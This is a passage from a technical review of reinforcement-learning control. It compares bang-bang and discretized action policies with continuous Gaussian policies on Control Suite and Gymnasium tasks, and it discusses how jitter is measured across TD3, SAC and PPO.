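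The failure on Humanoid also doesn't prove that walking there requires intermediate commands. The student has to imitate a gait that the Gaussian teacher developed with the full range of commands, whereas a policy trained from scratch with only the extremes could learn a different gait that suits them. Seyde and colleagues report no breakdown of Bernoulli policies trained from scratch on this task.

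### Changed bodies and faulty sensors

Control engineers commonly worry that a bang-bang controller, which always pushes at full force, can overshoot badly when a sensor reading is late or wrong, while a gentler controller has time to correct itself. Seyde and colleagues tested for this weakness using disturbances from the Real-World RL suite, which modifies simulated tasks to make them more like real ones.

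In one group of tests, they trained MPO on versions of the Cartpole, Walker and Quadruped with altered mass, body proportions, and friction or damping. Examples on the project page include a larger pole, longer thighs, shins or torsos, and a slippery floor. Bernoulli and Gaussian policies learned about equally well in every setting, which shows that the original match did not depend on one particular choice of body. Each policy was trained on the same body it was tested with, so these results do not show how a policy copes with an unexpected change.

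The tests with faulty sensors do address this, because the policies had trained under ideal conditions. The faults were as follows.

| Fault | Setting |
|---|---|
| Delay | All readings arrive 6 control steps late |
| Noise | Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 |
| Dropped readings | With a probability of 5%, a reading becomes 0 for 5 steps |
| Stuck readings | With a probability of 5%, a reading stops updating for 5 steps |
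| Lower control frequency | One tenth of normal on Cartpole, one fifth on Walker, one quarter on Quadruped |

These are substantial faults. At 40 to 100 control steps per second, a 6-step delay is 60 to 150 milliseconds. If a new dropout can begin at any step when the sensor is working, about a fifth of readings are missing.

Seyde and colleagues divided each policy's return under a fault by its return without one, to compare policies with different starting levels. Both types of policy kept about the same share of their return. These scores come from 40 runs according to the main text, but from 20 according to the appendix (five for each of four seeds). Either number is enough to reveal a large difference in robustness, but not to rule out a moderate one.

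The test with a lower control frequency also provides evidence about jitter. At one fifth of the normal frequency, the Walker holds each command for five steps. A policy that relied on alternating between -1 and 1 at every step to imitate a gentle push could no longer do so, and should lose more performance than a Gaussian policy, which can send the gentle push directly. The Bernoulli policy did not lose noticeably more. This is only weak evidence that it did not need very fast switching, because two policies that both deteriorated badly would also look alike.

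All of these disturbances affect what the policy senses or how often it acts. None of them heats a motor, wears out a gear or limits how quickly a force can change direction. The simulations did not support the engineers' concern about overshooting, but they also did not test how rough commands affect the hardware.

### What follows from equal returns

The small losses on most tasks fit Huang and colleagues' suggestion that extreme commands may earn the most reward. They do not refute Novati and Koumoutsakos, who blamed the critic, because a task that can be solved well with only extreme commands may also have good solutions that use intermediate ones.

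He and colleagues provide evidence that extreme commands are not necessary, at least for the walking legs they tested. They replaced the clipped Gaussian with a Beta distribution, which produces only values inside the allowed range. The share of commands near a limit fell from 89% to 15%, and the average return rose from 12,389 to 13,698.

Even where theory proves that the optimum is bang-bang, a policy can score almost as well with mostly intermediate commands. In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, Shamass (2026) trained SAC to bring a cart to rest at a target as quickly as possible, which is essentially the one-kilogram mass problem from the discussion of optimal control. Each step subtracts one point from the score. The optimal policy scores -30.3 on average, and SAC reached -31.6, a little over one step slower. Only 32% of SAC's commands used at least 90% of full force.

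Shamass also tried a modified SAC with an extra training term that pushes commands towards whichever limit the critic prefers. The resulting policy sent near-limit commands 99% of the time but failed to reach the target in 98% of the trials. It had the right commands for this task but sent them at the wrong moments. A Bernoulli policy that scores well must therefore have learned good timing, and a histogram full of extreme commands does not by itself show that a policy is good.

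Policies with equal returns can also move the body differently. The Cheetah's reward depends only on forward speed, so a steady run and a series of lurching bounds earn the same reward if their speeds match at every step. Seyde and colleagues compare returns and command histograms, neither of which would reliably distinguish the two gaits.

Their measurements don't show how often the commands switch, either. A Bernoulli policy can switch rarely or be extremely jittery, depending on its probabilities. If p stays at 0.99, successive samples differ about 2% of the time, which is roughly one switch per second at 50 steps per second. At p = 0.9 they differ 18% of the time, or 9 switches per second, all caused by random sampling. A policy that always sends the more probable command would have no such switches, though it could still alternate when the state changes.

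He et al. counted flips between extreme commands on Dog Stand, a Control Suite task in which a dog with 38 actuators only has to stay on its feet. They trained three versions of PPO that differed in the bonus for randomness. The first computed the bonus from the bell curve before squashing, which rewards a wide spread and ignores where the mean lies. The second had no bonus. The third computed it from the squashed commands, which also draws the mean away from the limits, because commands bunched together at a limit are less random. A flip in the table is a jump from above 0.9 to below -0.9, or the reverse, between consecutive steps.

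| Bonus for randomness | Return | Commands beyond ±0.9 | Flips per second, with noise | Flips per second, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before squashing | 470 | 46% | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| None | 464 | 24% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| After squashing | 594 | 5% | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The policies in the top two rows have almost the same return, but with noise the first flips nearly six times as often. Switching off the noise only halves its flips, so part of the switching comes from the means. The policy that flips least has the highest return here, although on the muscle-driven legs the version without a bonus scored best. These are averages over only three seeds per version, and the dogs earned roughly half of the possible return, so stronger policies might behave differently. Still, such a large difference in flips at almost the same return shows that return is a poor measure of switching. The Gaussian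 and Bernoulli policies of Seyde and colleagues could differ just as much in how often they flip.

### Gymnasium tasks

Seyde and colleagues used eight tasks, all from the Control Suite, so their result may not hold for HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, for which many returns have been published. A fast bang-bang gait on HalfCheetah is plausible, because one exists for the Control Suite's Cheetah, which has a similar body and uses the same physics engine. Novati and Koumoutsakos's measurements on the OpenAI Gym tasks also suggest that extreme commands are frequent, at least with DDPG. But they did not restrict the policy to those commands, so they could not measure how much the restriction would reduce performance.

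Gymnasium's usual action cost and its practice of ending an episode after a fall could both make that loss larger than on the Control Suite. A Bernoulli policy incurs the maximum action cost at every step. The size of this cost depends on its weight and on the range of the commands. Gymnasium's documentation lists a range of -0.4 to 0.4 for the 17 torques of its Humanoid, so the square of a full-strength command is 0.16 instead of 1. A single mistimed push can also topple Hopper and forfeit all later reward. The action cost should have an effect similar to that on Cartpole Swingup, where the restricted policy solved the task but earned less. The effect of falls is harder to predict from tasks that never end early.

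## Experiments that vary how finely commands are divided

A policy can choose each actuator's command from a short list of evenly spaced values, a compromise between allowing only -1 and 1 and allowing anything in between. With three commands the list is -1, 0 and 1, and with 21 it runs from -1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Researchers have tried lists of 2 to 1,001 commands. If policies with longer lists earn clearly higher returns, fine control of force is useful for these tasks.

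### Lists of commands on the Gymnasium tasks

In *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization*, Tang and Agrawal (2019) replaced the Gaussian policy with one that assigns a probability to each of K commands for each actuator separately. With K = 2, this is the Bernoulli policy. They left the learning algorithms otherwise unchanged and mostly used 7, 11 or 15 commands. The table shows average returns after 10 million steps with PPO and with TRPO, an older algorithm that also limits the size of each policy update.

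| Task | PPO, Gaussian | PPO, list | TRPO, Gaussian | TRPO, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,598 | 4,824 | 1,576 | 3,081 |
| Ant | 4,445 | 3,256 | -76 | 2,687 |
| Humanoid | 3,905 | 5,119 | 1,156 | 3,908 |
| Walker2d | 3,500 | 3,390 | not reported | not reported |

The list usually did better, with Ant under PPO the clear exception. Tang and Agrawal report the best result from three list lengths, which slightly favours the list.

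Tang and Agrawal also varied K more widely over a fixed number of training steps. Performance was best with 7 to 15 commands and only slightly worse with about 50, but it dropped drastically with two, which they attribute to a lack of control capacity. The drop with two commands conflicts with the 2021 Control Suite experiments, in which PPO with a Bernoulli policy roughly matched PPO with a Gaussian policy. Gymnasium's action costs and early endings may explain the difference, but nobody in these experiments removed either to see which mattered, or tested a set of three commands that includes zero.

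Surprisingly, a policy with fewer commands to choose from can beat one with more. Tang and Agrawal illustrate one possible reason with a one-step problem whose reward curve has two peaks. Four of five Gaussian policies got stuck at a poor solution, because a bell curve has only one peak and moves gradually. All the policies with 11 separate commands reached the best reward.

Bian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RN-D*, propose noise in the updates as another reason. Suppose every command earns the same reward R. The ideal update is then zero, but an update computed from a single sample is not. For a Gaussian with spread σ, the average squared update to the mean is R²/σ² per actuator, which is 100·R² at σ = 0.1. For a list of K commands, the average squared update to the scores that determine the probabilities is at most R²·(1 - 1/K), which is always below R². These figures refer to different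 outputs of the network, so their ratio doesn't translate directly into learning speed. However, the noise Bian and colleagues measured during training was also consistently larger for Gaussian policies, often by orders of magnitude.

A version of PPO with 41 commands per actuator, each with its own probability, and an improved network got higher returns than Gaussian versions on five Gymnasium tasks, most clearly on Ant and Humanoid. Most of the gain disappeared when the policy kept the 41 outputs but used the probability-weighted average command as the mean of a Gaussian. The gain therefore came mainly from how a policy with separate probabilities learns, so it is little evidence of how fine a command has to be.

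Bian and colleagues varied the number of commands in the list. Performance was often stable between about 11 and 101 commands and frequently fell with many more. A policy with 1,001 commands can represent nearly everything a policy with 101 can, so performance fell because the policy was harder to learn. They did not test lists of two or three commands.

### A separate value table for each actuator

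All these policies store probabilities. DQN's list of values, one for every possible action, is impractical for a body with many actuators. Three commands for each of the Dog's 38 actuators make 3^38 combinations, or about 1.35 billion billion. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-Learning*, avoid this with Decoupled Q-Networks (DecQN). The network outputs a separate value for each command of each actuator, 114 numbers for the Dog, and the value of a whole action is their average:

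Q(s, a) = (Q₁(s, a₁) + … + Q_M(s, a_M)) / M

M is the number of actuators, and a₁ is the command to the first of them. To find the best action, the program only has to find the best command for each actuator. Suppose the commands -1, 0 and 1 have values of 4, 5 and 7 for one actuator, and 6, 3 and 2 for another. The best action is then 1 for the first and -1 for the second, and its value is 6.5, the average of 7 and 6. During training, DecQN sends random commands 10% of the time to explore.

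An average of separate values for each actuator cannot represent every way in which actuators depend on each other. For example, if two actuators should push in the same direction, an action might have a value of 1 when they agree and -1 when they disagree. The values of the two agreeing actions then add up to 2, and those of the two disagreeing actions add up to -2. An average would make these sums equal, because each sum includes both of each actuator's values once. DecQN did not reliably solve a one-step game of this kind when disagreement was heavily penalized.

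It did solve the game when the actions accelerated a point mass over 1,000 steps. Each actuator's values depend on the full state, so the current velocity can coordinate the two actuators' choice of direction. Walking is more like this longer game. The optimal control formula also suggests that averaging loses little on most locomotion tasks, because over a short control step Q depends on the action mainly through w·a, which is a sum of one term per actuator. Seyde and colleagues make a similar argument for systems whose dynamics depend linearly on the command.

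With three commands per actuator, DecQN was competitive on the Control Suite with D4PG and DMPO, two leading continuous methods of the time, and sometimes better, including on the Dog and on a Humanoid with 21 actuators. D4PG and DMPO are versions of DDPG and MPO whose critics predict a distribution of returns instead of an average. The comparison used 10 seeds per task and the same settings throughout. Training took 1 million steps on Walker Walk, 3 million on Cheetah Run, 5 million on the Dog tasks and 10 to 30 million on the Humanoid tasks.

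Comparing DecQN with 3 commands to DecQN with 21 isolates the effect of a short list, which these results cannot do because DecQN differs from D4PG and DMPO in more than its commands. The longer list contains all three commands of the shorter one, so the best achievable return with 21 commands is at least as high. Seyde and colleagues found both versions highly competitive, with no obvious benefit from the 18 additional commands. They expected longer lists to slow learning because there is more to explore. DecQN also worked with camera images and only two commands per actuator, although it lost some performance on the Humanoid.

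### Commands that set a position or a speed

Commands to the Control Suite's walking and running bodies set forces, and the bodies' mass smooths out the resulting motion. Constantly switching between full force in each direction moved the 1-kilogram mass discussed earlier back and forth by about 0.025 millimetres. If the command set the speed instead, switching between +1 and -1 metre per second at 100 steps per second would move the mass by 10 millimetres, 400 times as far. If the command set the position, the two extremes would be two distant postures.

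Seyde and colleagues used DecQN to control a simulated Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot. DecQN chose each joint's target angle from 31 options, and a separate controller computed the torques. The robot followed a circle and a path with sideways jumps about as well as it did with PPO. Choosing from a fixed set of angles can therefore work for position commands, but the experiment doesn't show how many angles are needed because it didn't include a smaller set.

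In *Growing Q-Networks*, Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024) tested speed commands directly. Their method starts with a short list of commands and lengthens it during training, typically from 2 to 3, 5 and 9. Each longer list keeps the old commands and adds one halfway between each neighbouring pair, so the first addition is 0, followed by ±0.5, then ±0.25 and ±0.75. The network has outputs for all nine commands from the beginning, but the method excludes those not yet on the list when choosing actions and computing learning targets. All outputs share the network's earlier layers, so a new command starts with a reasonable estimate of its value. The list grows either at regular intervals or when the return appears to have stopped improving.

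The idea is to explore with large pushes and refine the movement later. The 2024 experiments on the Control Suite penalized large actions, which favors smaller commands even when the body doesn't need them. The more informative test here used a simulated Sawyer robot arm whose actions set speeds.

The arm performed poorly with only the two extreme commands but well once more were added. A version that grew from 9 to 65 commands did better than DecQN with a fixed nine and about as well as D4PG on average. Seyde and colleagues conclude that speed control tends to need finer commands.

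Their earlier results weaken this conclusion somewhat. In 2022, DecQN controlled the same arm competitively with just three values per command, on tasks from the same collection, MetaWorld. One of those values was zero, so the arm could stop, and the tasks had no penalty on actions. The 2024 tests subtracted half the sum of the squared commands from the reward, or 2 points per step when all four commands are at full strength. The poor start with two values per command may therefore come partly from this penalty and the lack of a zero.

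The advantage of 65 commands over nine is better evidence for precision. Nine commands already include 0 and 0.25, and the penalty for 0.25 is only about 0.03 points per actuator, so choosing even smaller commands would barely reduce it. But these experiments used four seeds, and the result concerns an arm that handles objects, so it may not apply to walking with torque commands.

### Two, three and nine commands on eight tasks

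In October 2026 Nooranbakht and colleagues compared several of these methods on eight Control Suite tasks, with up to seven seeds and 1 million steps. Their own method, SGQN, starts with three commands (-1, 0 and 1) and can grow to nine. It was meant to add commands next to promising ones and remove poor ones, but the list grew the same way on every task, to seven and then nine, because the commands' estimated values differed too little to tell them apart.

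The study has no Gaussian baseline. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives scores for SimbaV2, a recent method with continuous commands, on the same eight tasks after 1 million steps, averaged over five seeds. The table combines the two sets of results, with the number of commands per actuator in brackets.

| Task | DecQN (3) | Bang-bang PPO (2) | Bang-bang MPO (2) | Growing Q-Networks (2 to 9) | SGQN (3 to 9) | SimbaV2 (continuous) |
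|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 172 | 515 | 648 | 603 | 788 | 920 |
| Walker Walk | 389 | 548 | 967 | 948 | 957 | 976 |
| Walker Run | 119 | 258 | 738 | 585 | 713 | 817 |
| Quadruped Walk | 168 | 396 | 812 | 739 | 924 | 962 |
| Hopper Hop | 1 | 27 | 203 | 174 | 257 | 290 |
| Fish Swim | 80 | 193 | 485 | 561 | 715 | 826 |
| Reacher Easy | 182 | 754 | 959 | 966 | 962 | 983 |
| Reacher Hard | 9 | no data | 943 | 953 | 951 | 967 |

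Bang-bang MPO beat SGQN on both Walker tasks by more than the standard deviation between seeds, even though it never had more than two commands. It trailed on Cheetah Run and Quadruped Walk, but its runs there varied widely, with standard deviations of 244 and 199. Five runs on Cheetah Run near 750 and one near 150 would produce almost exactly the reported average and spread. A low average like this can come from a few runs that failed to learn rather than from a limit on how fast a two-valued policy can run.

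Bang-bang PPO did poorly throughout. Bang-bang MPO had the same two commands, so they alone can't explain PPO's poor results. One million steps is also a short training run for PPO. Tang and Agrawal trained PPO for 10 million steps, and Bian and colleagues trained it for 5 million on the Gymnasium tasks.

Nooranbakht and colleagues' DecQN scores are far below those of the original experiments. The original Cheetah Run experiments trained for three times as long, which explains part of the gap on that task, but on Walker Walk both used 1 million steps. Nooranbakht and colleagues did not tune DecQN or investigate the gap. Their version updated the network only once every eight steps, but so did their Growing Q-Networks, which scored 948 on Walker Walk. Bang-bang MPO scored 967 on the same task, so DecQN's 389 is poor evidence against using a list of three commands.

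SGQN updated its network at every step, eight times as often as Growing Q-Networks, so its lead over that method may have nothing to do with the list. Changes within SGQN are easier to interpret:

| Version of SGQN | Fish Swim | Hopper Hop | Quadruped Walk | Walker Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 718 | 254 | 927 | 713 |
| No commands removed | 726 | 255 | 928 | 710 |
| All nine commands from the start | 722 | 252 | 818 | 684 |
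| Different exploration rule | 508 | 0 | 250 | 547 |

These are averages over five seeds. Starting with all nine commands made little difference on Fish Swim and Hopper Hop. The lower averages on the other two tasks came from three failed runs, while the remaining runs did about as well as the full method. A coarse start seems to make learning more reliable without raising the return of a successful run. The effect varied by task in a smaller test with three seeds, where starting with five or seven commands instead of three lowered the return on Hopper Hop from 256 to about 227 and raised it on Walker Run from 712 to about 730.

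The exploration rule mattered far more. The full method usually sends the command with the highest value and occasionally sends a random one. The alternative turns the values into probabilities, which were nearly equal because the values were similar. Nooranbakht and colleagues did not tune this alternative, but its failure shows that a difference in exploration can easily hide the effect of a longer list. They also did not test a version that keeps three commands throughout, so their results can't show whether the six added commands improved the final policy.

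### How coarse control compares with current methods

SimbaV2 has the highest score on all eight tasks. Its lead over the best method that chooses from a list of commands is only 9 to 17 points on Walker Walk and the two Reacher tasks, but 79 on Walker Run, 111 on Fish Swim and 132 on Cheetah Run. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because Nooranbakht and colleagues averaged returns from training, when the policies were still exploring. In the last episodes, SGQN sent random commands about 1% of the time, while DecQN and Growing Q-Networks did so 10% of the time.

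More frequent learning updates don't explain the lead. SimbaV2 holds each command for two simulator steps and makes two updates per command, so it averages one update per simulator step, as SGQN does. With half as many updates, SimbaV2 still scored 917 on Cheetah Run and 813 on Walker Run.

The comparison also can't show that continuous commands are the reason, since SimbaV2 uses a different network and a different way of stabilising training. Differences in the learning method can change the score more than tenfold, even among methods that all use continuous commands. *WIMLE* (2026) compares several such methods on the Dog and Humanoid tasks after 1 million steps, with a maximum score of 1. SAC reaches 0.069, SimbaV2 0.808, and WIMLE, which learns a model of the environment, 0.897.

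Current continuous methods also learn much faster on these large bodies than DecQN did in 2022, when it trained for 5 million steps on the Dog and up to 30 million on the Humanoid. Gymnasium returns have risen similarly. SimbaV2 scores 12,022 on HalfCheetah and 7,429 on Ant after 1 million steps, while Tang and Agrawal's list-based PPO scored 4,824 and 3,256 after 10 million. Their Gaussian PPO also scored far below SimbaV2, and the task versions may differ, so this comparison, too, is better evidence of progress in learning algorithms than of the effect of dividing commands.

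Coarse control is still competitive on the easier Control Suite tasks, but it no longer matches the best published returns on the harder ones. The evidence does not show that coarse commands cause the gap. Testing this would require training a current learner such as SimbaV2 with two, three and many commands per actuator while keeping everything else unchanged.

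## Measuring jitter and comparing algorithms

The studies of restricted commands compare policies by return, which does not measure how often a command changes. To study jitter, researchers record the commands and reduce them to a single number. Several such metrics are in use, and they can differ in which of two signals they rank as rougher.

### Measures of jitter

The simplest measure is the average change from one command to the next. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) squares each change before averaging, while other researchers average the absolute values. Squaring gives large jumps much more weight. With absolute values, a jump of 2, from one limit to the other, counts 20 times as much as a change of 0.1. With squared values, it counts 400 times as much. The flip count that He and colleagues used on Dog Stand ignores every change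 smaller than 1.8.

Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, so it describes the motion of the body, not the command. When commands set torques, a sudden change in command causes a roughly proportional change in acceleration, so the average change in command per step is a reasonable substitute for jerk. It fails when commands set positions, because acceleration then depends on how the target moves over several steps.

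Most comparisons of algorithms use the smoothness score that Mysore and colleagues introduced. It relies on the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies:

Sm = (2 / (n·f_s)) · Σ M_i·f_i

Here M_i is the amplitude of the i-th sine wave, f_i is its frequency, n is the number of waves, and f_s is the number of control steps per second. Fast waves count for more than slow ones of the same amplitude, and a lower score means a smoother signal. Earlier work looked for the highest peak in the spectrum. Mysore and colleagues summed over all frequencies instead, because neural networks' commands often had moderate amplitudes across the spectrum and no clear peak.

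The score can be higher for slow switching between extreme actions than for a small, fast tremor. Suppose a policy runs at 100 steps per second and alternates between +1 for 25 steps and -1 for 25 steps. This produces a 2 Hz square wave, about the pace of a stride. Its Fourier transform has components at the odd harmonics, which are 2, 6, 10, 14 Hz and so on. The k-th harmonic has an amplitude of about 1.27/k and a frequency of 2·k, so k cancels and each harmonic adds about 2.5 to the score. Twelve of them lie below 50 Hz, the fastest oscillation possible at this step rate, for a total of about 31. A tremor in the form of a 40 Hz sine wave with amplitude 0.1 adds only 0.1 × 40 = 4.

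The score therefore rates a calm bang-bang gait as almost eight times rougher than a tremor at 40 Hz, because the sharp edges of a square wave contain high frequencies too. (The calculation treats the square wave as continuous. With the actual samples, the total is about 35.)

For a regular square wave, the score barely depends on how often the command switches. Halving the frequency roughly doubles the number of harmonics below 50 Hz but halves what each one adds. At 1 Hz, the 25 odd harmonics below 50 Hz add up to about 32. Even the time-optimal plan for the one-kilogram mass, which switches once in 2 seconds, gives about the same sum.

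Irregular signals score much higher than a regular tremor of the same power. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 has the same average power as the 40 Hz tremor but spreads it over hundreds of frequencies. The score adds amplitudes rather than energies, so many small waves score higher than a single large wave with the same total power. The table compares the three signals over 10 seconds.

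| Command signal | Mean absolute change per step | Mean squared change per step | Full flips per second | Sum in the smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square wave, full size, 2 Hz | 0.08 | 0.16 | 4 | 31 |
| Regular tremor, size 0.1, 40 Hz | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0 | 4 |
| Random noise of the same power | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 | 50 |

The tremor is the roughest signal by mean absolute change, the square wave by mean squared change, and the random noise by smoothness score. A high smoothness score can come from sharp switching, irregular jitter or both, and it is not possible to tell which from the score alone. A plot of the whole spectrum is more informative. For example, Kobayashi and Yamanaka plotted the spectrum of a simulated swimmer's commands, in which the stroke's basic rhythm and its harmonics were separately visible.

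### Two scales for the same score

Mysore and colleagues (2021) reported a score of 0.009 for TD3 on Ant, while recent papers report about 2 for the same algorithm and task. *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (Christmann, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the 2021 formula but reports scores on the larger scale.

The scores probably differ because the programs scale the Fourier transform differently. *POISE* (2026), a paper on smoothing policies through the critic, prints a formula that uses raw Fourier sums, which grow with the length of the episode, instead of amplitudes. If the M in the 2021 formula is the amplitude of a sine wave, the newer formula gives a score T/4 times as large for an episode of T steps. An Ant episode can last 1,000 steps, which makes the factor 250. Multiplying the 2021 Ant scores by 250 gives 2.27 for TD3,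 1.63 for SAC and 1.52 for PPO. The recent papers report 2.04 to 2.16 for TD3, 1.72 to 2.29 for SAC and 1.46 to 1.94 for PPO, so the converted scores agree fairly well with the recent ones.

On the larger scale, the full-size square wave scores about 0.3 and the tremor 0.04. Over 1,000 steps, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.38 would score about 2.6, the same as a command that jumps from one limit to the other at irregular moments, on average once every 15 steps. The newer formula's sum stops just below the highest possible frequency, so a command that alternated perfectly between +1 and -1 at every step would score zero, though a learned policy is unlikely to be that regular.

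### Four algorithms on four tasks

Mysore and colleagues trained 11 agents with each of four algorithms on four OpenAI Gym tasks: Ant, Reacher, Pendulum (swinging a pole upright with a motor) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft gently). The table gives the average smoothness score in thousandths for the unmodified algorithms, with the average return in brackets.

| Algorithm | Pendulum | LunarLander | Reacher | Ant |
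|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 47.6 (-146) | 34.9 (217) | 4.6 (-4.3) | 2.7 (225) |
| TD3 | 43.9 (-153) | 37.9 (271) | 5.7 (-6.5) | 9.1 (3,088) |
| SAC | 9.3 (-140) | 8.1 (278) | 6.0 (-6.0) | 6.5 (3,366) |
| PPO | 9.3 (-669) | 11.4 (169) | 4.5 (-4.4) | 6.1 (3,735) |

The clearest comparison is between TD3 and SAC on LunarLander, because they earned nearly the same return. TD3's jitter score there was 4.7 times SAC's. The ratio was also 4.7 on Pendulum, although TD3's scores on that task varied widely between agents. DDPG was about as rough as TD3 on both tasks.

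Ant is the only one of the four tasks that involves walking, and the algorithms rank differently on it. TD3 had the highest score and DDPG by far the lowest. But DDPG's average return was 225, less than a tenth of the other algorithms' returns, so its ants barely learned to walk. A policy that has learned little may look very smooth because it sends nearly constant commands. Similarly, PPO's low score on Pendulum came with a return of -669, so many of its agents failed to keep the pole upright. Smoothness scores are therefore of little use for comparing algorithms unless the agents have learned the task.

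The four algorithms' scores are close together on Reacher. Mysore and colleagues attribute the limited room for improvement on Reacher and Ant to the bodies' dynamics. They used a different code library for PPO than for the other three algorithms, so the implementation could account for part of PPO's difference.

### TD3 compared with SAC

*DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, September 2026) and *POISE* (November 2026) repeated the comparison between TD3 and SAC on more tasks. Both used five training runs per algorithm and task. The scores in this table are on the larger scale.

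| Task | TD3, September | SAC, September | TD3, November | SAC, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 1.82 | 0.40 | 1.58 | 0.32 |
| Pendulum | 2.31 | 0.48 | 1.90 | 0.51 |
| Reacher | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hopper | 3.06 | 0.71 | 2.65 | 0.78 |
| Walker2d | 1.94 | 0.75 | 1.82 | 0.71 |
| Ant | 2.04 | 1.94 | 2.16 | 1.99 |

TD3's scores are 2.6 to 5 times as high as SAC's on LunarLander, Pendulum, Hopper and Walker2d. The gap is at most 8% on Ant, and there is almost none on Reacher. Both papers follow the same experimental protocol, so their agreement shows that the pattern is not an accident of a few training runs, but not that it would hold in other settings. The 2021 experiments used different code and give similar ratios on LunarLander and Pendulum, which is some evidence that it would.

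Differences in return don't explain the pattern. In the November experiments, TD3 had a higher return than SAC on Hopper (3,595 against 3,168) but a lower one on Walker2d (4,596 against 4,843) and Ant (4,856 against 5,380). SAC's smoothness score on Walker2d was 39% of TD3's, even though its return was slightly higher.

The evidence from the Control Suite is more limited. *Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control* (2026) evaluated both algorithms on the suite's Walker task with seven smoothness-related measures and five training runs. TD3 was 15% to 35% rougher on all seven measures, a far smaller gap than on Gymnasium's Walker2d. TD3 also had the higher return on the Control Suite task, 717 against 514, but both returns varied by more than 200 points between runs.

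Mysore and colleagues guessed that SAC and PPO learn smoother policies because their randomness helps them explore more states and actions. But randomness alone does not make a policy smooth. In He and colleagues' Dog Stand experiments, PPO with a bonus for a wide spread of actions flipped between extremes far more often than PPO without a bonus, even with the noise turned off.

*POISE* proposes a more specific mechanism. TD3 trains its policy towards the action with the highest value according to a single critic. If the critic has two peaks of almost equal height, a small change in the state can change which peak is higher, and the best action jumps from one to the other. SAC trains its policy towards a probability distribution proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the lower of two critics' estimates and α sets the strength of the bonus for randomness. The average of this distribution changes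 gradually even when the higher peak changes.

Suppose the only good commands are -1 and 1, with values of 5.00 and 5.02, and the values are reversed in the next state. The best command then jumps from 1 to -1. With α = 0.2, the distribution gives the better command a probability of about 52.5% in each state, so the average command moves only from 0.05 to -0.05.

The example exaggerates the effect because SAC normally fits a single bell curve, which may settle on one of the two peaks instead of averaging them. But it shows how a bonus for randomness could soften the switching that the optimal control formula predicts when w is near zero.

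Measurements of TD3's critics support part of this account. The critics had several ridges along the main direction in which the policy's actions varied, and the best action jumped between these ridges from one step to the next. On Hopper, the best action moved by 0.48 per step. The policy did not follow every jump, and the correlation between its commands and the critic's best action was 0.62 on Hopper and 0.87 on Walker2d. *POISE* did not repeat this analysis for SAC, so nobody has shown that SAC's policies are smoother because they average over such ridges.

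*POISE* builds on *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026), which treats TD3 and SAC as alike because both follow the slope of a critic to approximate its best action. If this fully explained roughness, the two algorithms should produce about equally rough actions whenever their critics have similar shapes. The large gap on Hopper suggests that their critics differ or that SAC's randomness contributes.

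### PPO compared with SAC

The ranking of PPO and SAC varies by task and by paper. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, January 2026) gives scores for both algorithms. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, October 2026), which Kwak and Hwang co-authored, gives new scores averaged over ten training runs. All the scores below are for the algorithms without any smoothing.

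| Task | PPO, January | SAC, January | PPO, October | SAC, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Pendulum | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Hopper | 1.71 | 0.86 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
| Walker2d | 1.76 | 0.82 | 1.68 | 1.27 |
| Ant | 1.50 | 1.72 | 1.46 | 2.29 |

In both papers, PPO was rougher than SAC on Walker2d and smoother on Ant. On Hopper, PPO's roughness score was twice SAC's in the January paper but lower than SAC's in the October paper. The October difference is uncertain because the 95% intervals of the two averages overlap. PPO's average return was 2,658 and SAC's was 2,656, so a difference in return does not explain it.

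SAC's score on Hopper rose from 0.86 in January to 1.51 in October, and its score on Pendulum more than doubled. The experiments with TD3 produced SAC scores on Hopper of 0.71 and 0.78. Scores for the same algorithm on a task of the same name can therefore differ by a factor of two between papers, which is more than many of the differences between algorithms. A comparison is meaningful only if one team trained and scored both algorithms in the same way.

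Tuning is one possible cause. Ahn and colleagues used published settings that other researchers had tuned for each algorithm and task, while the two TD3 papers copied a protocol whose networks use a different activation function. Neither paper by Kwak, Hwang and their colleagues isolates the setting that caused the change on Hopper. The October version of SAC also scored lower on Hopper, at 2,656 compared with 3,349 in January.

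On Ant, roughness is hard to separate from return. In the October tests by Ahn and colleagues, SAC earned 3,656 and PPO only 1,411, so the SAC ants moved much better and may have needed larger or quicker commands. In the 2021 tests, PPO and SAC had similar returns and similar roughness scores. Both comparisons would fit the idea that better gaits are rougher, but PPO's results across papers do not. PPO scored 1.94 at a return of 833 in the experiments of Christmann and colleagues, who trained for only 400,000 steps, and 1.46 at 1,411 in those of Ahn and colleagues. Its converted 2021 score was 1.52 at 3,735.

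SAC does better than PPO on a different measure, even on Hopper. Ahn and colleagues searched for pairs of states that led to almost the same next state and compared the commands in those states. The average squared difference between commands was 0.384 for PPO and 0.172 for SAC on Hopper, and 0.535 for PPO and 0.253 for SAC on Walker2d. PPO's commands therefore depended more strongly on small differences between states, although they had the lower smoothness score over time on Hopper.

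### Noise, limits and control frequency

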